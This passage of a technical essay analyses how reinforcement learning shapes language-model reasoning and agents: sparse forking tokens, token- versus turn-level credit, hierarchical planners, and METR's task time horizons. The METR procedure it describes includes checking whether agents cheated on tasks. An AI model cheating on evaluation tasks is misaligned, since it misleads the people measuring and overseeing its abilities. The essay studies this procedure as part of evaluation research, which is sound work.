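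| Trained model and contest year | Trained tokens added to base solutions | Base tokens added to trained solutions |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, 2024 | 38 (accuracy from 8% to over 25%) | 29 (from 26% to about 8%) |
| DAPO, 2024 | 280 (from 8% to over 44%) | 173 (from 45% to about 8%) |
| SimpleRL, 2025 | 13 (from 5% to over 14%) | 31 (from 13% to under 4%) |
| DAPO, 2025 | 230 (from 5% to over 33%) | 181 (from 32% to under 4.5%) |

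The swaps that lowered accuracy show that the trained models depended on these tokens. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was responsible for most of the effect.

On the same 2024 problems, the same base model needed 38 corrected tokens to match one trained model and 280 to match the other. This method therefore counts the corrections that separate two particular models, not a fixed number of choices in each problem. The same base model can appear to face more choices when it is compared with a stronger trained model.

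Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found similar sparsity in four other pairs of models. The two models in each pair disagreed about the most likely token at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. Where they disagreed, the base model usually ranked the trained model's choice about second, and almost always in its top five. They describe reinforcement learning as "sparse policy selection", meaning that it chooses among options the model already has.

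They also report that replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at every disagreement reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This result is nearly guaranteed because both models always wrote their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement produces essentially the trained model's own solution.

In a more informative test, they inserted the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was above 1.2, without checking whether the two models disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. The resulting accuracy matched the trained model's for one pair of models, came close for another, and was substantially better than the base model's for the other two.

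The same study offers some of the best evidence that difficulty rises with the number of real choices. Akgül and colleagues built a training method that adjusts a model's choices only at high-entropy positions and keeps its behaviour elsewhere close to the original. Training on 50 problems, with 20 attempts at each, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2% and cost about $5. Full reinforcement learning on 57,000 problems reached 48.5% and cost an estimated $6,300. If a model already ranks the right options highly, it may need very little training to choose among them.

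### Synonyms and plans

Many of the 250 borrowed tokens don't look much like decisions. Across all the joint solutions, the trained model replaced "Perhaps" with "Maybe" 1,309 times, more often than it replaced "So" with "Wait" (872 times). Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 of its own attempts. About 75% of the replacements were ordinary rewording, and another 12% changed only the formatting of mathematics. Words that opened a solution, paused it or began a check made up less than 3% of the replacements, or about six per solution.

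The experiment doesn't test those six tokens separately from the rest, so it can't show that only they matter. Meng and colleagues also found that the base model's tokens were mostly reasonable substitutes for the ones they replaced, yet putting enough of them into the trained model's solutions eliminated its advantage. A change of wording can alter the probabilities of everything that follows. If the substitutes had only added noise, one might expect them to help about as often as they hurt, but accuracy fell steadily. At least some word choices that seemed unimportant must therefore have influenced the rest of the solution.

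In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to identify decisions by the function of the words. They collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They call the tokens in these phrases (for example, "let's try a different approach") "planning tokens" and all others, including those in calculations, "execution tokens".

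Entropy is fairly good at finding planning tokens but also selects many other tokens. More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but planning tokens made up less than 10% of that group. Many of the rest were variations in phrasing or calculation that need not change the overall approach.

In the billing example, the top 30% would be 1,500 tokens. Fewer than 150 of them would be planning tokens, or at most about 30 to 50 phrases, which is close to the few dozen decisions that the argument for language depends on. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues looked for phrases that recur in many solutions, and their list isn't exhaustive. It could easily omit "the bug is in the date helper", which is specific to one task but determines whether the repair succeeds.

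Several uncertain tokens can also belong to one choice. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, found that high-entropy tokens cluster in short stretches of text. They had a model write solutions, return to selected points and write alternative continuations, with a fixed computing budget. They then measured how often this produced at least one correct answer:

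| Where the model branched | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random points | 10.0% |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 12.0% |
| Evenly spaced points | 13.3% |
| Starts of the highest-entropy sentences | 17.3% |

Branching at the most uncertain tokens did slightly worse than spacing the branches evenly, because the branches kept falling in the same small part of the solution. Choosing branch points by entropy averaged over whole sentences worked best. The differences are only a few percentage points, but they suggest that a sentence may be a better unit for counting choices than a token.

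### Three definitions of a choice

These experiments use different definitions of a choice:

- **Uncertainty:** The model gives a substantial probability to more than one token.
- **Difference from a trained model:** A better version of the model would write something else.
- **Influence on the outcome:** A plausible alternative would change the chance of success.

The argument for language depends on influence because decision depth counts influence, and only over alternatives the model might plausibly write. A digit in a calculation isn't a choice if the model would never write a different one, even though changing almost any digit could ruin the answer.

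Influence also takes the most computation to measure, because a researcher has to let the model finish its solution many times from each alternative. For a solution of 6,200 tokens, testing two alternatives at each position with 16 completions each would take almost 200,000 completions. Uncertainty and difference are attractive substitutes because the model can calculate both in one pass over the text.

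These two substitutes overlap heavily. Zhang and colleagues compared the positions where reinforcement learning had changed the model's probabilities most with the remaining positions. When one position is drawn at random from each group, the base model is more uncertain at the most-changed position about 95% of the time. So the base model's probabilities are a good guide to where training will change it, though not to which token it should write there.

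Neither disagreement between models nor entropy reliably measures a token's influence. In *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one. After training levelled off, the two models persistently disagreed on token types that made up about 18% of the small model's output. The researchers banned 200 candidate types one at a time. Only 3.5% of the bans clearly reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, and 1.5% did so on an instruction-following test. A type's entropy did not correlate significantly with the effect of banning it.

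This is good evidence that two models can differ persistently on tokens that hardly affect the result. It is weaker evidence about individual positions, because Jiang and colleagues banned each token everywhere. A model that can't write "So" may write "Therefore" instead, even where the decision to draw a conclusion matters a great deal.

A token can also affect the outcome when the model is almost certain of it. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the billing bug is in the function that calls the date helper. The entropy there is low, but if the agent is wrong, the repair could fail. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO changed the model's probabilities at some positions where the base model had been confident, as well as at uncertain ones. This evidence is indirect, because they didn't test the effect of the confident positions separately.

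Huang, Meng and colleagues compared ways of deciding which of a base model's tokens to replace with a trained model's. The most efficient method replaced tokens to which the trained model gave a much lower probability than the base model did, and it matched the trained model's accuracy after replacing about 10% of tokens. Choosing positions by the overall difference between the two models' probabilities took more replacements, and choosing them by entropy took more still. Entropy selects many positions where the base model's token was already fine, and it can miss positions where the base model gave a wrong token a high probability.

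### From contest problems to tools

Wang, Yu and colleagues trained their largest model on mathematics, then tested it on programming problems. The version trained only on high-entropy tokens still did better than the version trained on all tokens. This is some evidence that the benefit isn't limited to mathematics, but writing a program in one response is different from working with tools over many turns.

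Training can also change where the forking tokens occur. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, trained models to decide whether two figures in a company's reports refer to the same fact. Models that imitated human explanations before reinforcement learning had forking tokens relevant to this task, while those trained by reinforcement learning alone tended to branch at general connecting words such as "but" and "because". A list of important words from mathematics may therefore be of little use for another task, or even for a differently trained model on the same task.

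Tools also change the consequences of a choice. In a mathematics solution, a model can write a wrong total, then "Wait", and correct it. An agent that deletes the wrong file may have no way to recover it. A file name inside a tool call could therefore greatly affect the outcome even if the model writes it with near certainty. But a tool's result can also correct a mistaken assumption that would have spoiled the rest of a purely written solution.

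In the closest comparison for agents, Shen and colleagues directly measured how much a web-search agent's decisions affected its reward and found that few made a large difference. This resembles the sparsity in mathematics, but they measured whole actions, so the result doesn't show how many of the tokens leading to each action were real choices.

The results from mathematics also depend on a strong prior. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model that Zhang and colleagues tested solved 61.6% of the contest problems at least once, and the trained model solved 61.4%. The base model could already write many of the solutions that training made more likely. The prior can be too weak, as it probably was for the version of the Minecraft agent VPT that never learned to smelt iron. An agent using unfamiliar software could face the same problem. Looking for uncertain tokens would then reveal few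 choices, because the agent wouldn't consider the step it needs.

One of the three choices in the billing example was whether to run all the tests after the first one passed. An agent that always stops after one test passes would write its closing message with almost no uncertainty, so the choice that made the repair fail would not show up as a forking token.

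## Does training treat a sentence as one action?

In the billing example, the environment receives only twelve tool calls, but training may treat the run as 5,000 decisions, one for each token. Action, exploration and credit can each use a different unit. Nearly all training methods for language agents explore by sampling tokens, and they differ mainly in whether they assign credit to a token, a turn, a plan or the whole run.

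### One update, two descriptions

The probability of a whole turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning then makes text more or less likely according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove that the two ways of describing the run have the same objective if rewards aren't discounted, and that

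∇ log π(turn) = Σ ∇ log π(token)

The change to the model that makes a turn more likely is the sum of the changes that make each of its tokens more likely. So if every token in a turn has the same advantage, training on tokens and training on the whole turn begin with the same update. Choosing between tokens and turns matters for estimating the advantage and for limiting how much the model can change before it collects new experience.

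GRPO, a widely used method, estimates the advantage by comparing several attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. As He, Zhu and colleagues explain, every token in an attempt then gets that attempt's advantage. GRPO therefore assigns credit as though the whole attempt were a single action, even though it works on tokens.

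PPO instead trains a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. A token-level critic makes a new prediction after every token, so each token can have its own advantage. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes accurate prediction harder, because some steps add a single token and others add an entire web page. Its critic makes one prediction per turn, and the whole response gets one advantage.

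Training per turn also makes it practical to rely more on the critic. Together with the discount factor γ, a setting called λ controls how much later surprises affect the credit for earlier actions. A lower λ reduces noise but makes the result depend more on the critic's accuracy. Li, Zhou and colleagues got good results with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 per turn. With these settings, a surprise at the last of the twelve tool calls still has about 28% of its weight when it is credited to the first. The same settings applied per token would leave early tokens with no usable signal, so token-level PPO had to keep both at 1.

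Whether the action is a token or a whole turn also affects PPO's safeguard against changing the model too much in one update. PPO typically removes the incentive to raise an action's probability further once it has risen by 20%. If an update makes each of a turn's 100 tokens 1% more likely, no token comes near this limit, but the whole turn becomes 2.7 times as likely. Ren and colleagues show that the guarantee for token-level training includes an extra penalty for this drift, and that doubling the maximum turn length roughly quadruples the penalty. The penalty is a worst-case bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

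Recent methods combine these choices in different ways. *ERA* (2025), which trains agents for simulated physical tasks, estimates one value per turn. *AT²PO* (2026) limits the model's change in each turn, while *TreeHCA* (2026) gives each token the advantage of its turn but measures the model's change over the whole run. Ren and colleagues keep some token-level credit by setting the average advantage in a turn from the turn as a whole, then raising or lowering the advantages of individual tokens around that average.

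### Tokens against turns on the same tasks

Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, WebShop and Sokoban. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product, chooses options such as size and colour, and buys it. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes, and a box pushed into the wrong place may get stuck there. The table gives the average reward, which is on a different scale for each task.

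| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | training collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | training collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | training collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The agents wrote the same kinds of action throughout, so the difference between the two PPO columns comes from the unit of learning. Turn-level training always did better, but by at most 0.03 in WebShop. In Sokoban, where some moves are irreversible, it earned 19% more reward with the smaller model and 29% more with the larger one. The unit of learning can therefore matter a good deal, but two tasks are too few to show that irreversibility is the reason for the larger gap in Sokoban.

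Ren and colleagues looked for a natural unit in the predictions of a token-level critic, which they used to train a search agent. They examined 2,048 of the agent's runs, containing 16,323 turns. Although the critic could change its prediction at any token, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in predicted reward in the median run.

This fits the idea that a turn is one decision but doesn't prove it. Search results arrive between turns, so the prediction may change there because the agent has learned something, even if the decision that mattered was the choice of a word in the query. The figures also come from a single training run.

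### Giving the plan its own credit

A turn is often still a small action, such as one click. Hierarchical methods add a larger unit, usually a written subgoal that takes several turns to complete. ArCHer, from 2024, is an early example for language models. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe it as learning values for turns while updating the model token by token.

GLIDER, the method in *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), applies this division at two levels. A language model writes a subgoal, then the same model, with a different prompt, takes several actions to achieve it. The upper level learns from the task's reward, and the lower level receives a reward of 1 for completing its subgoal. A critic scores each subgoal or action as a complete sentence, and that score weights the training of every token in that sentence. Training uses recorded runs, a third of them expert demonstrations.

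GLIDER's main test was ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. On unseen tasks, it scored 68.3 out of 100 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 52.3 for the best earlier method tested and 53.9 for a version of GLIDER with only one level. The hierarchy also raised the score from 41.9 to 50.2 when the model only imitated the recordings. Imitation doesn't involve assigning credit for a reward, so some of the benefit must come from learning to write and follow subgoals.

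Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAC*, train a planner and an executor in the course of live attempts at the task. The planner writes a list of subgoals at the start, and the executor works through it, writing a marker when it finishes each one. As in GLIDER, a single model plays both roles. Each round of training has two phases:

1. The model writes several plans for the same task. The executor tries each one without learning, and only the tokens of the plans receive credit.
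2. The plan that earned the most reward stays fixed. The executor tries it several times, and only the tokens of the actions receive credit.

Attempts in the first phase differ in their plans, and attempts in the second differ in how the executor carries out the same plan. This separates bad plans from bad execution, which a single score for the whole run can't do. It also avoids the problem of a controller that changes while the planner is learning, because only one of them learns at a time.

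The table compares HiMAC with methods that have no separate planner, using models with 7 billion parameters. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. GiGPO extends GRPO by also assigning credit to individual turns, based on a comparison of the actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 14.8% | 7.8% | 25.0% |
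| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% | 83.9% |
| GiGPO (better of two versions, where both were tested) | 90.8% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| HiMAC, with both levels learning at once | 85.3% | 74.8% | not tested |
| HiMAC | 92.1% | 84.1% | 87.5% |

HiMAC beat GRPO by 14.5 percentage points on ALFWorld and 18 on WebShop. But GiGPO achieved about nine-tenths of the ALFWorld gain and half of the WebShop gain without a hierarchy. When both levels of HiMAC learned at once, it did worse than GiGPO on ALFWorld and about the same on WebShop. A hierarchy is therefore not enough on its own, and much depends on how it learns. Stopping the executor after a fixed number of steps, instead of when it produces its "finished" marker, lowered the score by about four points on each task.

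Jin and colleagues also report that HiMAC needs fewer training rounds. It reached 75% success on ALFWorld after about 110 rounds, compared with 115 for GiGPO and 150 for GRPO. But each HiMAC round includes two groups of attempts, so if each group is as large as GRPO's, HiMAC used more attempts in total.

These results also show that GRPO doesn't always collapse on Sokoban. Jin and colleagues used it to train models that solved most of the puzzles. Their models took images as input, whereas Li, Zhou and colleagues used text.

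Changing what an agent reads can matter as much as changing its unit of learning. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the growing history of past turns with the current observation and a short summary of progress on the current subgoal. The planner received the list of completed subgoals and the latest summary. Using the same Llama model as GLIDER, their agent completed 97.8% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with GLIDER's 75.4%, and scored 77.8 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, compared with GLIDER's 68.3.

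Both agents have a hierarchy, so it can't explain the difference between them. When Zhen and colleagues removed parts of their system, losing the summary hurt performance most, though losing the hierarchy hurt it too. Their agent beat earlier methods even before reinforcement learning, but it had extra help from subgoals and summaries that another language model had written for the expert demonstrations. It sometimes ended a subgoal too early or too late, which Zhen and colleagues list as a limitation.

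### Larger actions inside a network

In all these methods, the agent still explores by sampling tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues consider this too inefficient when rewards are rare, so they had an agent choose instead among patterns of activity inside a network, each of which can guide many actions.

Their experiments used small networks, not large language models. The networks had six to eight layers and, by a rough count, a few million parameters, and they learned from recorded movements instead of text. A "token" here is a move on a grid or a command to a robot's joints.

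In the grid world, an agent must step on coloured cells in a set order. It earns a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and nothing otherwise, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode. The recordings show sequences of six colours, built from three fixed pairs. The test sequence has twelve colours, or six pairs. In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant visits coloured areas by controlling eight joints. The recordings show three visits, and the test requires four.

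The method has four stages:

1. **Learning from recordings.** A sequence model learns to predict the next action and observation from recordings of expert agents. It receives no rewards or labels for the agents' goals. Kobayashi and colleagues then freeze it, so nothing in it changes afterwards.
2. **Finding larger actions.** A second network, the metacontroller, reads the activations halfway through the frozen model. It produces a code of eight numbers, which determines how to alter those activations. It learns codes that make the frozen model better at predicting the recorded actions.
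3. **Learning when to switch.** A switching signal β between 0 and 1 decides how much of the old code to replace. The new code is β × proposal + (1 − β) × old code, so the code stays the same at 0 and changes completely at 1.
4. **Learning from reward.** A new policy chooses a code, and the frozen model acts under its influence until the signal calls for another. Reinforcement learning changes only this policy.

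While learning the codes, the metacontroller receives the entire recording, because an agent's first few steps may not reveal where it is going. A penalty discourages it from putting too much information into the codes. The policy that replaces this part in stage 4 receives only information from the past, since a real agent has no access to the future.

The learned signal was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it switched when the recorded agent changed its goal, even though nobody had labelled those moments. The result closely resembles an option, with the frozen model and a fixed code as the policy and the switching signal as the stopping rule, which a sentence lacks.

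### One success in a million

Ordinary fine-tuning started from the same pretrained model and used a method similar to GRPO. The model sampled one action at a time and completed the test sequence in only about one in a million attempts. It failed to learn either task within a million episodes because there was almost never a success to reinforce. Choosing codes led to a high success rate on both tasks.

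The grid world test was especially hard for the pretrained model because none of the test's five transitions from one pair of colours to the next appears in the recordings. If the model had, say, a 6% chance of making each transition correctly, it would complete all five about once in a million attempts. If an agent instead chose one of four codes for each pair at random, with equal probability, and every code worked, it would get all six pairs right about once in 4,096 attempts.

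Real codes were less reliable. In the ant task, switching to a code for "go to blue" partway through an episode raised the chance of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. The codes were sampled before any reinforcement learning, so the final agent may have chosen better ones, but abstraction leakage is possible here too.

In Kobayashi and colleagues' tasks, long-lasting actions seem to have been necessary for learning from success as well as for finding it through exploration. They also trained a version that had to choose a new code at every step, and it too began with a high success rate but failed to improve on it. By contrast, Liu and Jing's option-critic agent did just as well when it chose a new option at every step, and Nachum and colleagues attributed most of the benefit of hierarchy to exploration.

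When an agent learns from individual actions, randomness in every action adds noise to the update. An ant episode can last 500 steps with eight joint commands each, which makes 4,000 numbers, while four codes of eight numbers make only 32. For a simplified case with one code per episode, Kobayashi and colleagues show that the noise in their update doesn't grow with the number of steps. But the update also contains less information about how each code affects the individual actions.

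The model had to be frozen. When it kept learning alongside the metacontroller, the system usually switched once at the start and then kept the same code, much like the learned options that took over an entire task. Success in the later reinforcement learning stayed close to zero.

Kobayashi and colleagues caution that they designed the tasks to have a hierarchical structure. The recordings also contained every basic skill the agent needed, and the metacontroller learned best from clean demonstrations. The experiments show that a network trained to predict one action at a time can contain useful larger actions, but not that such actions are as easy to find in a large language model or that a language model needs them.

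### Can a good prior replace the hierarchy?

A sceptic could reply that a language model can already explore in large steps while sampling one token at a time. If it writes "I'll check the helper function first", those words stay in its context and influence everything that follows. Sampling a different word at a forking token can therefore lead to a different plan. Kobayashi's models could output only movements, so they couldn't write down a plan and then follow it.

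Language agents also tend to start with a much better chance of success. The 7-billion-parameter model in Jin's experiments solved 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks before any training. If all tasks were equally hard, 72% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one success for GRPO to reinforce. If only one attempt in a million succeeded, about eight groups in a million would. Token-level training works when the starting model succeeds often enough, as it does on many popular tests for language agents.

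If a strong prior makes hierarchy unnecessary, the benefit of hierarchy should shrink as models get better. Jin's results fit this prediction. When the model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, HiMAC's lead over GRPO fell from 17.1 to 14.5 points on ALFWorld and from 26.6 to 18.0 on WebShop.

GLIDER's results suggest the opposite. On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, its hierarchy added 5.1 points with a 1-billion-parameter model, 4.4 with 3 billion and 14.4 with 8 billion. But without the hierarchy, the 8-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter one, which came from a newer release, so the 14.4-point gain may partly reflect a weak baseline.

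The case for hierarchy is weak on tasks like ALFWorld, where crediting individual turns achieves nearly as much as a full hierarchy. It is stronger on WebShop, where HiMAC beat the better version of GiGPO by about nine points with the larger model and 16 with the smaller one. However, HiMAC gives the agent both a written plan and separate credit for it, and Jin and colleagues didn't test a one-level agent that writes the same kind of plan before it acts.

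These tasks are also short. Jin and colleagues limited WebShop and Sokoban to 15 steps, while the software repairs that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns. When the whole attempt gets a single score, a longer run has more turns that can be wrongly credited or blamed, and the extra penalty that Ren and colleagues derive for token-level training grows in proportion to the number of turns. A hierarchy may therefore be more useful on long tasks than in these experiments, provided the agent succeeds often enough to learn anything.

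## Does human working time measure how many choices an agent faces?

The training experiments in the last section used mostly short tasks. The best-known evidence that agents can handle much longer ones measures length in human working time. An agent's task time horizon is the length of task, timed on people, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Human time is a better guide to which tasks are hard for agents than to how many choices those tasks contain, so an eight-hour horizon does not show that an agent can make a whole working day's decisions without a serious mistake.

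### How to measure a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable timings.
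2. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks whether it succeeded and whether it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. With β = 1 and a horizon of eight hours, the agent should complete 67% of four-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be two hours.

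The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages, and they need to look up less. An agent that completes an eight-hour task may therefore make far fewer decisions than a person would, although METR gives no figures for how the number of actions grows with human time.

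### From two hours to a working week

Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval is wide partly because METR's collection had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that collection.

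METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

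The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, the 50% horizons of recent models also fell by up to 20%.

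### Two tasks that take an hour

Human working time could track the number of choices in a task, because people spend much of that time deciding what to do. A longer task usually has more parts, and each part is another chance to go wrong. But people also spend time typing, reading and repeating steps, so two tasks that take equally long can involve very different numbers of choices.

In one hypothetical task, a clerk copies sixty scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, at one minute each. In another, a programmer spends an hour finding out why a payroll program occasionally pays someone twice, then fixes it with one line of code.

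Suppose that an agent copies each invoice correctly 99% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that one error spoils the spreadsheet. Its chance of copying all 60 invoices correctly is 0.99^60, or 55%. Suppose also that it can diagnose half of the faults that are as subtle as the one in the payroll program, and that it always gives the same diagnosis for the same fault.

| | Sixty invoices | Subtle faults |
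|---|---|---|
| Human time | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Steps that could spoil the result | 60 easy ones | 1 hard one |
| One run succeeds | 55% | 50% |
| Two runs both succeed | 30% | 50% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 98% | 50% |

These tasks would look almost equally hard on METR's curve, but they need different remedies. The agent could write a script that reads all the invoices, which would replace sixty small risks with one or two choices. It could also copy them twice and compare the results, since the two copies would usually have errors in different places. Neither remedy helps with the payroll fault, because there the agent has to notice something it consistently misses.

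METR tries to exclude tasks like the invoices by looking for coherent pieces of work that no one could trivially split up, so it would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. But a coherent task can still have long routine stretches. For example, moving a program to a new database may mean making much the same change in sixty places that all have to agree.

Agents' actual results look more like the column for subtle faults. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs of a task would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. So a 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and much less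 whether it slips during a particular run.

A task can also take humans longer without being much harder for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

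The kind of work also matters. METR has found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). These categories may also differ in task length, so the contrast is only suggestive.

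Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in real work. At 80% success, the horizons Naam estimates from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain, because Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of model ability, and critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Even so, gaps this large are hard to explain if an hour of human work involves roughly the same number of choices, of similar difficulty, in every task.

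For very long tasks, human hours may overstate the length of the chain of dependent choices. Cotra points out that debugging a single failing test is almost impossible to divide among people, because each step depends on the ones before it. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project that takes several person-years nearly always consists of smaller milestones. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would take instead, which would discount work that can proceed in parallel. However, Cotra expects that dividing up a project well enough could itself be a long task, perhaps taking two months for a six-month project.

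### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, links human time to the number of chances to fail. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

success = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of eight hours completes 25% of 16-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 2.6 hours, 90% on tasks of about 73 minutes and 99% on tasks of about seven minutes.

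Ord suggests that this pattern would arise if each task were a series of many subtasks that all had to succeed. If every hour of human work contained the same number of equally risky choices, human time would be proportional to decision depth. But the formula depends only on the total risk. Sixty choices with a 1% risk of failure each give the same success rate as six choices with a 9.6% risk each, so we couldn't infer the number of choices in a task even from a perfect fit.

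Judging by eye, Ord found that the exponential curve, which has one parameter, fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, though better for some models and worse for others. If the exponential curve is correct, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every model, which is simple to check.

| Model and source of the estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
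|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original 2025 estimate | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's March 2026 estimate | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |
| GPT-5, 2025 estimate | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

The March 2026 figures appear in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and the GPT-5 figures appear in a post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved from below the prediction to above it although the model did not change, so one ratio is weak evidence for or against the prediction. GPT-5's ratio is further from the prediction, since a half-life of 137 minutes predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and the reported horizon is 25 minutes.

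People's results depart from the model more clearly. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would mean about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. The pattern could also come from combining people of different abilities, because the more capable ones make up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

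Ord also takes a constant failure rate as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes, but a constant rate alone doesn't show this. Suppose an agent makes an average of one serious mistake per hour. If it never recovers, its half-life is about 42 minutes. If it catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, its half-life is almost seven hours, but its failure rate is still constant. Better recovery may simply lengthen the half-life. Kwa and colleagues name a growing ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons time horizons have risen.

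### The same task, run twice

In February 2026, Ord changed position and argued that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. An agent that got through the early choices would then be less likely to fail at later ones, perhaps because it had settled on a sound approach. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a time-horizon curve can't establish this, because failure rates that are constant within each task but differ between tasks can produce the same curve.

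Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. Its apparent failure rate is 27% in the first hour but only about 6% an hour between the fourth and the eighth. The rate falls even though no task becomes safer, because by the fourth hour the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and almost all of its remaining successes are on easy ones.

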